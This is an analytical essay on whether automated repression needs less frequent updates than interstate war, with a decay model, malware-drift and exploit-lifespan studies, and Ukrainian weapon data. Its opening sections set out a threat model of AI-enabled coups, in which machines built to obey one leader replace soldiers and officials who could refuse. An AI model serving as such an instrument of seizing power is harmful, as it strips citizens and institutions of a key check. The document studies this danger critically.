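# Whether internal repression needs less frequent system updates than interstate war

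## What updates have to do with engineers' power over a regime

Automated coercion is surveillance, censorship, policing or armed force carried out mostly by machines and software. Examples range from internet filters that block banned websites to drones that pick their own targets. Governments can use these systems against their own population or another state's armed forces. In both cases, the people targeted look for ways to evade the systems, and engineers update the systems in response. The question is whether engineers have to make these updates less often for internal repression than for interstate war, and whether a ruler who has already replaced soldiers and police with machines could then dismiss the engineers too.

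### Rulers and the people who can refuse them

*The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Amor Mundi, 2013) opens with a passage from "On Violence" by the philosopher Hannah Arendt. She observed that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and a network of informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

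Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop a modern version of that exception in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. They start from the same dependence. Even a dictator needs many willing people to staff the armed forces, run the government and work in the economy. Some of those people will balk at orders they think illegal or monstrous, and they count that reluctance among the main checks on power in history. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example from South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse.

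AI could remove the check by replacing the people who might refuse. A human soldier's loyalty has to be won and kept, whereas a developer could build a machine to obey one person. Davidson and his co-authors give several reasons why governments might end up with such machines. Leaders have an obvious interest in them, and a head of state can plausibly argue that military robots ought to obey the commander-in-chief. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when the law and the leader disagree, and in a war scare few people would insist on settling that question before the robots are deployed.

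The replacement need not be complete. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He also said that a president whose soldiers would not move against a protest could send drones to clear it, probably without shooting many people, and the protesters would go home.

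All this depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and on institutions giving it these jobs. Forethought also suggests a rule, which it calls speculative, that fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising by humans. The rule would keep people who can refuse orders in the role where a would-be autocrat most wants to replace them.

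### Why engineers may remain

Arendt's push button leaves out the people who keep it working. A contributor to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva came close to making this point, arguing that a ruler with autonomous weapons need not fear that his enforcers will grow dissatisfied or ask for a raise. But whether he can survive on automated violence, the contributor adds, will depend on the type of regime, its free resources, its foreign aid and its technological capacities. For now, people make up a large part of technological capacity.

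Forethought does not expect engineers to stay irreplaceable. In one of its scenarios, a leading AI company replaces its own senior engineers with an AI system. Another route to a coup is weapons research with no human staff left to blow the whistle. If AI systems can write every update, engineers lose their power over the regime in both repression and war. The comparison between the two therefore matters most before then, when machines can police a street but people still have to write and repair the software.

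Engineers could be powerful in that period. In a later article on government AI, Forethought points out that researchers at AI companies currently have a lot of bargaining power, citing their salaries, and proposes that they pledge to boycott certain uses of their work. A commenter on the forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* imagined a future in which the most effective nations are those that best motivate some thousands or tens of thousands of exceptional AI engineers, while the state watches and manipulates everyone else.

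Engineers' power over a regime depends on when the regime needs them. Suppose a government wants cameras on every road out of the capital that read number plates and alert the police when a wanted car passes. Until the cameras exist, the engineers can stop the project by declining to build it. This is build-time leverage, the power engineers have because a system cannot be created without them. It mostly ends once the cameras work. Suppose drivers then discover a clear film that blurs plates in photographs, and the cameras start to miss cars. If only the engineers can fix that, they have run-time leverage, the power they have because a system cannot keep working without them. If drivers never discover the film, the government can keep using the cameras without the engineers.

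Building a government's weapons can give a company little power over that government. On AXRP, the host asked Davidson whether a company with "a ton of fighter planes" had ever staged a coup. Davidson knew of none, and gave two reasons. Soldiers have to operate the weapons, and there are several suppliers, who would all have to collude. He expects AI to weaken both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one or two AI companies may end up supplying everybody. The number of suppliers also matters for engineers who want to restrain a ruler, because one team's refusal is a serious threat to a ministry only if it has no other supplier.

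Rulers also have a reason to replace engineers with loyalists. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on how dictatorships work, lists hiring political loyalists for positions that require competence as a common pattern. The dictator accepts worse work in return for a better chance of survival. An engineer who can stop the police from functioning by staying home is an obvious person to replace in this way, but only if the police systems can still function with worse work. That condition is an inference from the survey, and much of the argument about updates depends on it.

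### What counts as an update

"Update" covers jobs of very different difficulty, and some of them need no engineer at all. The number-plate cameras can serve for all three kinds:

- A **list change** only adds or removes entries. A police clerk types in the plate of another wanted car.
- A **rule change** alters what the system looks for, within its existing software. The cameras begin to flag any car that leaves the city three times in one night.
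- A **code change** needs new software, a retrained model or new hardware. The cameras get a model that can read a plate through the film.

A system runs frozen when it keeps working without changes to its rules or code. Clerks may still edit its lists, and a mechanic may swap a broken camera for an identical one. The update interval is how long a system can run frozen and still do its job well enough. Clerks and mechanics can also refuse orders, but a government can usually replace them more easily than it can replace someone who understands the model.

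People who disagree about whether a system needs updating often mean different things by "well enough". Sometimes they mean only that the system keeps running. It may stop when a security certificate expires or the maker of the operating system withdraws support. This can happen without any opponent, and to a police computer as easily as to an army computer, so it does little to separate repression from war. Others mean that the system can beat the most skilled opponent. Almost every system is out of date from its first day by that standard. For example, a smuggler with a perfect copy of an innocent driver's license plate will get past the cameras whatever the police do to the software.

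The meaning that matters to a ruler lies between these. From here on, a system "needs updating" only when its effectiveness is about to fall below a threshold, the lowest level at which it still serves its owner's purpose. If the cameras catch seven wanted cars in ten and the interior ministry is content with five, the cameras don't need updating. How long a system stays above its threshold without updates depends on its initial effectiveness and its adaptation rate, meaning how fast the opponent's countermeasures reduce that effectiveness. A short decay formula can relate these quantities.

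Rulers find the threshold hard to set. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a constant struggle in China over how many mistakes the regime can tolerate, and whether punishing harmless people or overlooking real opponents is more dangerous to it. A regime that does not mind punishing innocents can keep a crude system for a long time by letting it flag more people. But if a regime needs its richer citizens calm and its factories running, false alarms may push it to update the system before missed dissidents do. The article also notes that major updates to AI systems in China can trigger security reviews and administrative scrutiny, so an update can take time and trouble on top of the engineers' pay.

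### The claim and its two steps

The strongest form of the claim is that a regime facing only an unarmed, poorly funded population could stop updating its automated coercion systems and keep control for many years. But to compete with a peer military, one with comparable technology, industry and funds, it would have to keep changing its weapons, perhaps every month. It could therefore dismiss the engineers behind its domestic systems long before it could dismiss the ones who serve its army, and nobody with technical skill would then be able to restrain it at home.

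The argument first claims that repression tolerates longer update intervals than war does. It builds on this to claim that longer intervals let a regime dismiss its engineers. No author appears to have directly stated or disputed the first claim.

Several writers have come close to this argument. Forethought gives different motives for automation in the two settings. It says militaries will automate because rivals force them to, and it cites earlier work on how states must keep upgrading their forces to avoid falling behind. For civilian government, the motives it gives are better services, efficiency and a leader's wish for loyal staff, none of which involves keeping pace with an opponent. Forethought draws no conclusion about updates from this difference, but the first step of the argument depends on it.

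The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument about ideas in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005). He thought that a totalitarian state's main difficulty is succession. As long as free countries exist alongside it, the state must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove those rivals. A similar argument applies to engineers, because foreign competition forces the regime to keep people it would rather do without. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists external competition and internal resistance as separate things a lasting totalitarian regime would have to eliminate, but this does not establish whether they require the same upkeep.

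The closest scholarly support for the first step is *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. It argues that commercial AI succeeds because it works in favourable institutional circumstances, which may be missing in the anarchic conditions of war, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict between states tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. The article is about armed forces. Applied to repression, its reasoning would imply that a government can create favourable circumstances at home. The government issues number plates and identity cards, can require people to register their phones, and can punish anyone who tampers with any of these, but it has no such powers over an enemy army.

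However, according to the same article, the liberal order that encourages AI innovation also enables more subversive forms of conflict. Orderly surroundings may help both an AI system and an opponent who hides among ordinary people and avoids open battle. If so, domestic police would face fewer countermeasures than an army does, but these would be harder to notice. A ministry could then believe its frozen system was still above the threshold after it had fallen below it.

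The step from rare updates to dismissed engineers seems weaker, because how often a regime needs engineers is a poor guide to how badly it needs them. A city may need its flood engineers only once in ten years, but it would still be unwise to dismiss them. A regime that froze its cameras for five years would need people who still understood them in the sixth, and those people could set their own terms. The regime might also have no separate domestic engineers to dismiss. If the same team maintains the army's drones and the police drones, the regime must keep that team while it has a foreign rival, and the team's members can refuse work on either. The domestic update interval would then hardly affect their power until the regime split the team in two or no longer had foreign rivals.

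## How an adapting opponent wears down a system that is not updated

### How opponents learn

People learn to evade a frozen system by encountering it, working out what it detects, trying countermeasures, keeping those that work, and telling others. A delay at any of these steps lets the system go longer without an update.

*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson, Peter Chalk and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, shows these steps in real conflicts. It describes how Palestinian armed groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) dealt with surveillance, weapon detectors and other defences. Jackson and his colleagues call the time before a group finds a way to counter a defence the "window of effectiveness". These groups had weapons and organisation, so unarmed dissidents would probably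 take longer to go through the same steps.

How much people learn from an encounter with a system depends on what they can see. If police stop a driver five minutes after he passes a number-plate camera, he can guess why, but if the camera only adds his journey to a file, he may learn nothing for years. The IRA learned about police methods from captured members and their trials, and deliberately provoked defensive systems to see how they would respond. A regime that tries its opponents in secret reveals less. But opponents can sometimes defeat a system without understanding it. The IRA found ways around the security forces' vehicle databases without knowing how the software worked.

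Testing a countermeasure can be easy and safe or very dangerous. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software (malware), cites research that found malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services, read the results, and revise the code until no scanner flags it. A failed attempt takes them a few minutes. A driver who tests a plate-blurring film on a police camera could go to prison, and the police may then question his friends. In war, soldiers die in failed attempts, but their army can order another attempt and ask the survivors what went wrong. A determined group can still succeed without a safe way to test. When the IRA's bombs stopped detonating as planned, it could not find out why, but it solved the problem through slow and costly trial and error.

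Money and skill matter most once an opponent knows how to evade a system. According to RAND, IRA members could reduce the value of sophisticated security cameras by wearing cheap baseball caps, but developing new weapons took a large investment. Searching every building and vehicle for listening devices took time away from the group's other activities, and members sometimes skipped precautions that they knew would work. This burden was greater for the IRA's small cells in Britain than for its larger organisation in Northern Ireland. A poor opposition movement might likewise know how to evade a system but seldom manage to do it.

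Countermeasures also have to spread. If a group can borrow one that already works, a security system may stop being effective almost immediately. In all four of RAND's cases, groups got past security checks by choosing people who did not fit the profile that guards were looking for, an idea that is easy to pass on. Other methods are harder to copy. The Tamil Tigers used satellite phones because they knew that the Sri Lankan government could not monitor them, but a group facing the United States could not have safely assumed the same. Even breakaway Irish groups that included former IRA members had trouble reproducing the IRA's more advanced methods, and some went back to simpler ones. A government repressing its own population has an extra way to slow this spread, since it may control both the cameras and the channels through which people would hear about the film.

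RAND concludes that a defence with fixed characteristics is a "static target" and may provide little security once an opponent has worked it out. RAND's evidence may exaggerate how often this happens, because it comes from what governments and others had made public, and RAND thinks it likely that the groups it studied never got around some technologies that remain secret.

### A simple model of decay

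A short formula can put numbers on the update interval. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. Let E(t) be a frozen system's effectiveness after time t. For the number-plate cameras, this is the share of passing wanted cars that they catch. E0 is the effectiveness at the start and r is the adaptation rate. F is the floor, meaning the effectiveness that remains whatever countermeasures the opponent finds. Then:

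E(t) = F + (E0 − F) × exp(−rt)

Effectiveness falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly as it approaches the floor. If the threshold H lies between the floor and the starting level, the update interval T is the time the curve takes to reach it:

T = (1/r) × ln[(E0 − F) / (H − F)]

If H is at or below F, the curve never falls to the threshold, so the system never needs updating. The table applies the formula to invented numbers for cameras that initially catch nine in ten wanted cars (E0 = 0.9).

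| Floor (F) | Adaptation rate (r) | Threshold (H) | Update interval (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 a week | 0.45 | about 7 weeks |
| 0 | 0.1 a week | 0.09 | about 23 weeks |
| 0 | 0.01 a week | 0.45 | about 69 weeks |
| 0.2 | 0.1 a week | 0.15 | no update needed |

A ruler with a threshold of 0.09 can let nine in ten wanted cars escape and still get what he wants from the cameras. Yet he gains only about 16 weeks over a ruler who needs to catch 45%. Each halving of the threshold adds seven weeks. To reach 69 weeks against opponents who adapt at 0.1 a week, he would have to accept catching fewer than one wanted car in a thousand.

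Making the opponent ten times slower, by contrast, makes the interval ten times longer. A high enough floor can make updates unnecessary. Suppose a fifth of wanted drivers can't afford the film or never hear of it. The cameras will go on catching those drivers indefinitely, so a ministry that needs to catch only 15% doesn't have to update the software. Even a floor slightly below the threshold lengthens the interval. With a threshold of 0.25, raising the floor from 0 to 0.2 lengthens it from about 13 weeks to about 26.

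The state's great superiority over unarmed people is, by itself, a weak reason to expect long intervals between updates to systems of repression. More promising arguments are that poor and frightened people adapt slowly, or that some tools keep working whatever people do. Superiority can contribute to both, for example when long prison sentences discourage people from testing countermeasures. But if testing is safe and news travels fast, people could learn to evade a vastly stronger government's filter within a few weeks.

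Malware detectors offer a real example of the curve, because researchers can freeze one and test it on later samples. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained standard detectors on those from 2013 and 2014, and never updated them. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. One detector scored 97% on unseen apps from its training period, 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025, when it missed 64% of the malware. Its false alarm rate stayed low throughout, so an owner who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

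The decline was faster at first, as in the formula. By a rough calculation, if the score had kept falling towards zero at its initial pace, it would have averaged about 25% in the later years. The decline was also uneven, with scores dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again in 2024. An older dataset that Haque and colleagues used for comparison looks more like a curve with a floor. Its score fell from 86% to 67% in the first year and then averaged 68% over the next four.

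These rates don't carry over to dissidents or armies, because malware developers get paid for their work and can test it safely. Some of the decline also came from changes in Android and in how people write harmless apps. The next section covers data on weapons in war, which are closer to the interstate war side of the comparison.

### When a single discovery is enough

Some systems work almost perfectly until they fail completely, rather than decaying gradually. For example, police spyware may enter phones through a single software flaw, and it fails when the manufacturer repairs that flaw. If discoveries that defeat such a system occur at a constant rate k, the chance that it still works after time t is exp(−kt), and its average life is 1/k.

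Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated such lifetimes from 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The exploits came from a private research group and covered 2002 to 2016, and all of them used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws not yet known to the public or the software's maker. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average life was 6.9 years, which corresponds to a k of about 0.145 a year.

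The average life of seven years overstates how long an owner can go without engineers if the tool must work on a particular day. At this rate, the chance that an exploit still works falls below 90% in less than nine months.

A constant rate of discovery also means that an exploit that has survived for five years is as likely to survive another year as it was on its first day, so replacing it on a schedule achieves nothing. The owner needs a spare, or somebody who can build a replacement soon after the exploit fails. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, estimated that keeping at least five working cyber weapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. They also found that makers of mobile phone software issued minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for industrial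 control systems. Not every update closes the flaw that a given exploit needs. But dissidents who know nothing about software can receive a repair automatically from the phone's manufacturer, and in this respect they may adapt faster than the engineers of a power station.

The 6.9-year figure is uncertain. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that more than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public, so the average depends on a curve extended beyond the observed data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the sample was small and possibly unusual. It also noted that the study measured when flaws became public, although an intelligence agency may find a flaw and keep it secret. The data end in 2016, and people may find flaws at a very different rate now.

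A tool can remain useful for some time after its target discovers it. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what the target of a cyberattack must do after the first use: detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and write and install a repair. Until then, the attacker can use the weapon again, sometimes on the same target. A poorly funded opposition group may be unable to complete these steps without help, even when it knows someone is reading its messages.

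### How often the opponent meets the system

Opponents learn from a system mainly when it is in use, and systems differ greatly in how often they are used. Millions of people encounter an internet filter every day, and some of them look for a way through, while many weapons are used against an enemy only in war. Whatever the opponent's skill, this exposure affects how long a system stays effective.

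*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) examines when a state should use a cyber weapon that it might lose by using it. To separate the effects of use and waiting, it defines a weapon's Stealth as the chance that it will still be usable in the next period if its owner uses it now, and its Persistence as the same chance if its owner holds it back. The paper reports that attacks that used zero-day flaws lasted an average of 312 days. Flaws that nobody was exploiting could last much longer. Over three years, other people independently found only about 3 to 5% of a large set of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

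Suppose, for illustration, that a tool has a 50% chance of surviving each year of use and a 95% chance of surviving each year in storage. If its owner uses it every year, it has about a 3% chance of still working after five years. If the owner stores it for four years and uses it in the fifth, the chance is about 41%.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, holding a weapon back is the better choice when using it is likely to expose it, when it stays effective in storage, and when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. An army preparing for a major war is often in this position. A censor usually isn't, because a filter blocks content only while it is running. But secret police could save an unused phone exploit for an attempted coup, and a foreign intelligence service can learn about an army's weapons before a war by studying them during exercises or buying an exported copy.

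Whether repression needs less frequent updates than war can depend on whether updates are counted per day of contact with the opponent or per calendar year. Suppose a day of contact with censored internet users reduces a filter's effectiveness by about 1%, and a day of battle reduces a weapon's by about 10%. Both start at 0.9, can decline without a lower limit, and need an update when they fall below 0.45. The filter lasts 69 days of contact and the weapon only 7, so the weapon needs updating about ten times as often per day of contact. But the filter is in contact with users every day, so it needs about five updates a year. The weapon needs about three a year if the army fights on only 20 days, and about one a week if it fights every day.

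A regime could therefore need more updates per year for repression than for interstate conflict, even if its population were much less capable than any foreign army. This is most likely when the regime censors constantly and rarely fights wars. A fair comparison would have to specify whether the army is at war and whether people can probe the domestic system every day.

### What the model leaves out

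The decay formula assumes that effectiveness falls fastest at the start. If a countermeasure spreads by word of mouth, effectiveness can instead fall slowly at first and then quickly. For months hardly any drivers have the film, and then within a few weeks most of them do. A ministry could mistake the slow early decline for a high floor and dismiss its engineers shortly before effectiveness collapses. The adaptation rate can also change if the police arrest the few people who know how to find countermeasures, or if those people find a rich sponsor.

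Opponents can also defeat a defence without making it less accurate. RAND describes groups that moved their operations to places the defence did not cover. If wanted drivers switch to roads without cameras, the cameras may still catch nine in ten of the wanted cars that pass them, while arrests fall sharply. Other groups attacked the technology itself, as the IRA did when it badly damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory with a bomb in 1992. Putting cameras on other roads or constructing a new laboratory building would restore much of what was lost without any change to rules or code.

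The formula also leaves out the work of making an update, some of which may not need engineers. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, trained programs to tell one family of Android malware from another, using about 23,000 samples in date order. The best type of frozen program averaged 84% accuracy. Programs retrained on every new batch of 50 samples averaged between 93% and 97%, depending on the type. Half of every test consisted of the same samples from a second family, so the frozen programs probably scored below 84% on the family that changed.

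The researchers then retrained only when an automatic check found that new samples looked different from earlier ones. In one typical setting, this kept accuracy within 2% of constant retraining with 58% fewer retrainings. Berruz Chungata and colleagues conclude that the whole update process could easily run automatically. If so, an owner could change a system's code frequently while employing very few engineers, and the time between updates would be a poor measure of those engineers' power.

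But their samples already had the correct family names attached. In practice, as *Trident* explains, experts usually label new samples before each retraining, which is slow and expensive. A regime would still need somebody to notice the wanted cars that its cameras had missed.

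## How quickly weapons lose their effect against another military

Most public figures on how fast weapons lose their effect in a modern war come from Ukraine. Both sides there have engineers, arms factories and foreign suppliers, so each can study the other's weapons and develop countermeasures. Western suppliers left some of the weapons they sent unchanged for months while Russia adapted to them, which comes close to the experiments where researchers stopped updating malware detectors to measure their decline. Nobody has deliberately run such an experiment on a weapon.

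### The Excalibur shell

The best-known case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS signals to steer itself to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. Russian jammers can drown out those signals with noise or transmit false ones that send the shell off course.

In a written statement to a US House of Representatives committee, Patt said that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time six weeks later (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Speaking at the same hearing, Patt gave the same percentages but said the fall took "a matter of a few months", according to the official record (House Armed Services Committee, *Too Critical to Fail*,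 2024).

Confidential Ukrainian assessments show a slower decline. The Washington Post, which obtained them, reported in an article carried by the Sun Journal that the hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% several months later. The Kyiv Post, relaying the New York Times, reports that the data covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate was 55% in January and 6% in August.

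The decay formula converts each account into a half-life, the time it takes the hit rate to fall by half, assuming the rate declines toward zero.

| Account | Fall in hit rate | Time taken | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% to 6% | six weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| Patt, speaking (House Armed Services Committee) | 70% to 6% | "a few months", taken as three | about 4 weeks |
| Ukrainian assessments (Kyiv Post) | 55% to 6% | seven months | 9.5 weeks |
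| Ukrainian assessments (Sun Journal) | 50% to 10% | "several months", taken as six | about 11 weeks |

Suppose an army updates the shell once fewer than one in five rounds hits its target. It would need an update after three weeks by Patt's written account, but after fourteen weeks by the Kyiv Post's figures. The adaptation rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of five or six, even for the most famous example of the war.

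The Ukrainian figures deserve more trust because they rest on a count of shells and on observers who watched where they landed. But according to the assessments, gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and many were not seen landing, so the 6% figure is uncertain. The New York Times saw only one of the two confidential reports and heard a description of the other, according to the version in The Japan Times. The Kyiv Post also lists possible causes other than jamming, such as crews entering the wrong height for a target or skipping some calculations. The newspapers did not explain what counted as a hit. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and the reason is unclear.

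In AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery*, a US Army official repeats the six-week figure to reporters, but she credits the Hudson Institute, so her statement adds no independent support.

Each account could be true of a different place. Russian ground-based jammers disrupt signals in a cone above them, so the shell might fail in one sector and still work in the next. One artillery commander said his unit had given up on Excalibur in early 2023, around the time the average across the three fronts was 55%.

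Ukrainian gunners had mostly stopped using the shell before the United States stopped sending it. The cost of a successful strike had risen from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, and ordinary shells were easier to prepare. The point at which an army gives up a weapon that is losing its effect evidently depends on what else it could fire.

### What an update bought

The manufacturer of the JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, updated it after Russia began jamming it. Ukraine first dropped these bombs in February 2023 and took Russia by surprise. According to the Sun Journal, hit rates fell within weeks as jamming pushed bombs off target by anything from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Improved guidance systems arrived in May, but Russia added more jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, about two months after the update.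 It still stayed above 60% for much of the year, while Ukraine abandoned the Excalibur shell. Comparing a bomb with a shell is loose, but it is the closest comparison in these records between a jammed weapon that engineers updated and one that they did not.

The speed of fixes also depends on where the engineers are. Patt reported that Ukrainian units with their own programmers got about 50% "efficiency" from their drones, while units that had to wait for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20%. He did not define efficiency, and units with programmers may be better in other ways. Ukrainian officials complained to the Washington Post about bureaucracy between them and the manufacturers. An American official replied that fixes had sometimes taken only hours or days, but gave no examples.

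The effect of lost accuracy depends on the target. Jamming can push the guided rockets of the American HIMARS launcher 15 metres or more off course. One Ukrainian official called the launcher "completely ineffective" after Russia adapted, although Kyiv still considers the rockets effective. Another official said that a ten-metre error in a strike on a pontoon bridge puts the rocket in the water. The same error would matter much less against a large depot.

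RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* observes that jamming can make the bomb less accurate but doesn't stop it from working. The bomb's guidance kit has motion sensors that estimate its position without GPS. The Kyiv Post reports that the US Air Force expects half the bombs to land within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. At that accuracy, at least half the bombs would hit a target more than 60 metres across even without GPS. In Ukraine, some bombs missed by far more than 30 metres. The Kyiv Post suggests that Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets may not have been able to give the bombs all the data they needed before release.

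### Drone radios

The usual figures for how quickly drones lose their effect are practitioners' estimates. Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023) quotes two from an electronic warfare conference that year. The British air commodore Blythe Crawford said that whoever produces version 1.1 of a device has eight weeks to produce version 1.2. Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve captain and technology entrepreneur, said that whatever he showed the audience would be obsolete within two months.

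Other estimates vary widely. Patt wrote that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, but at the hearing he said three weeks. He also estimated that a new weapon's peak effectiveness lasts only about two weeks. In September 2026 Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian volunteer drone project, told a forum in Kyiv that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

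All of these speakers had a reason to stress speed. Patt wanted Congress to make software approvals faster, Crawford and Kalinin were speaking to jamming specialists, and Berlinska wanted the state to act on engineers' forecasts of Russian technology six months to a year ahead. None presented measurements. Still, they had quite different jobs, and all of them put the interval between a few weeks and a few months.

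Some of these updates don't involve changing code. According to Breaking Defense, drone operators constantly change their control frequencies to get around jamming, and extend their range by relaying the signal through a second drone. A trained soldier can do either, but reprogramming the radio to transmit in a new way takes someone who understands its software. So even if updates come every eight weeks, a unit may not need an engineer that often.

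### Interceptions of ballistic missiles

Defensive systems can also lose their effect. Ukraine uses the American Patriot air defence system against ballistic missiles such as Russia's Iskander. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Ukraine intercepted 37% of these missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September. The Center for Information Resilience, a London research group, compiled the figures from Ukrainian Air Force data. Ukrainian and Western officials said Russia had modified the missiles to dive steeply or swerve just before impact. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also attributed Ukraine's difficulties to recent Russian improvements.

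The data can't support calculating a half-life from the fall in Ukraine's interception rate, though at face value it would be less than two weeks. In RUSI's *Iskander*, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal found that the rate rose from 15% between the start of 2025 and the summer to 37% for June to September as a whole, then fell to about 17% for most of October. They also warn against averages, because Ukraine tends to stop either all the missiles in an attack or none. It stopped none in 36 of the summer's 50 attacks, and six engagements accounted for 52 of its 67 interceptions. Some missiles also got through simply because none of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries was in range.

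The 6% interception rate for September is based on very few missiles. Welsch counts 188 cruise and ballistic missiles that month in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*. A fifth of them, about 38, were ballistic, and Ukraine shot down about two of those. In one attack that summer, it shot down 17 of 27. A similar attack in September would have raised the month's rate to nearly 30%.

RUSI accepts that interceptions have become rarer since about 2024, and it considers three explanations for the latest decline. Russia may be firing the missiles on a higher path, which lets them come down faster and turn harder but shortens their range. It may have improved the decoys that the missiles release, though RUSI knows of no concrete evidence for this beyond reports of a software upgrade. Or it may be overwhelming the defences with many weapons at once, which RUSI finds unconvincing because, on some readings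 of the data, Ukraine seems to do better against larger numbers.

The cause matters for counting updates because an army can need a code change in response to a much smaller change by its opponent. Most missiles can already fly several kinds of path, so a higher one would need little or no new software. Russia might then have reduced the value of a very expensive defence by changing a setting, while the United States had to alter Patriot itself in reply.

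### Russia's jet-powered drones

The most recent contest is over jet-powered versions of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. During 2025 Ukrainian manufacturers developed interceptor drones that made it affordable to shoot down the original, slower Shahed, but the new models outran these interceptors. The Geran-4 uses both speed and altitude to escape low-cost interceptors, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026). In late September 2026 Vladimir Putin said that Ukraine had no "antidote" to the new drones, according to *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (Meduza, 2026).

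*How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted 50 to 60% of Russia's jet drones in the summer, 66% in October, and 77.4% in the week of 22 to 28 November, when 255 of 1,126 escaped. Ukraine intercepted 91% of slower drones that week.

The share of Russia's jet drones that got through Ukraine's defenses fell from nearly half in early summer to less than a quarter by late November. It took five or six months to halve, far longer than Excalibur's hit rate did. Most of the fall came late, so the decay formula fits this case poorly. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) shows that the interception rate was still within its summer range in the last week of September.

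The delay came at least partly from manufacturing. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reported on 1 October that Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, too slow for jet drones. Faster prototypes had already hit jet drones, but manufacturers said that building enough of them and training pilots could take up to six months. Interception rates improved sooner than that, in part because Ukraine used other weapons it already had. Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, mentions F-16 and Mirage fighter jets and mobile gun crews alongside interceptor drones. An opponent with a large and varied arsenal can start to adapt before new weapons are ready.

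The overall trend in these figures is more reliable than any single change. The figures come from Ukraine's own armed forces, which have an interest in reporting success, and results vary widely from day to day. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) describes a raid at the end of September in which Ukraine stopped 84% of the jet Shaheds, days after the 55% headline. Reports also differ in whether they count jammed drones along with those shot down.

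Russia also kept changing its drones. By early November it had begun to use jet-powered versions of two more models, and Ukrainian troops were already intercepting them, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Using BM-35 and BM-70 Jet-Powered UAVs* (2026). Without such changes, the share of drones getting through might have fallen faster. Jet drones gave Russia an advantage, but they lack the low price that was the main attraction of the earlier ones. President Zelenskyy said Russian internal documents showed planned spending on such weapons for 2027, which Zoria's headline puts at $12 billion.

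Muchitsch notes that a new weapon may have lost much of its advantage by the time factories can mass-produce it. Ukraine's Bars, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, dates from 2024 and had entered mass production by April 2026, at least 15 months later. If each advantage lasts about five months and each new weapon takes 15 months to reach the front in large numbers, an army needs about three new weapons in development at any time. Its engineers would then be working continuously, even though the army replaced each weapon only after five months.

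### Parts that age quickly and parts that age slowly

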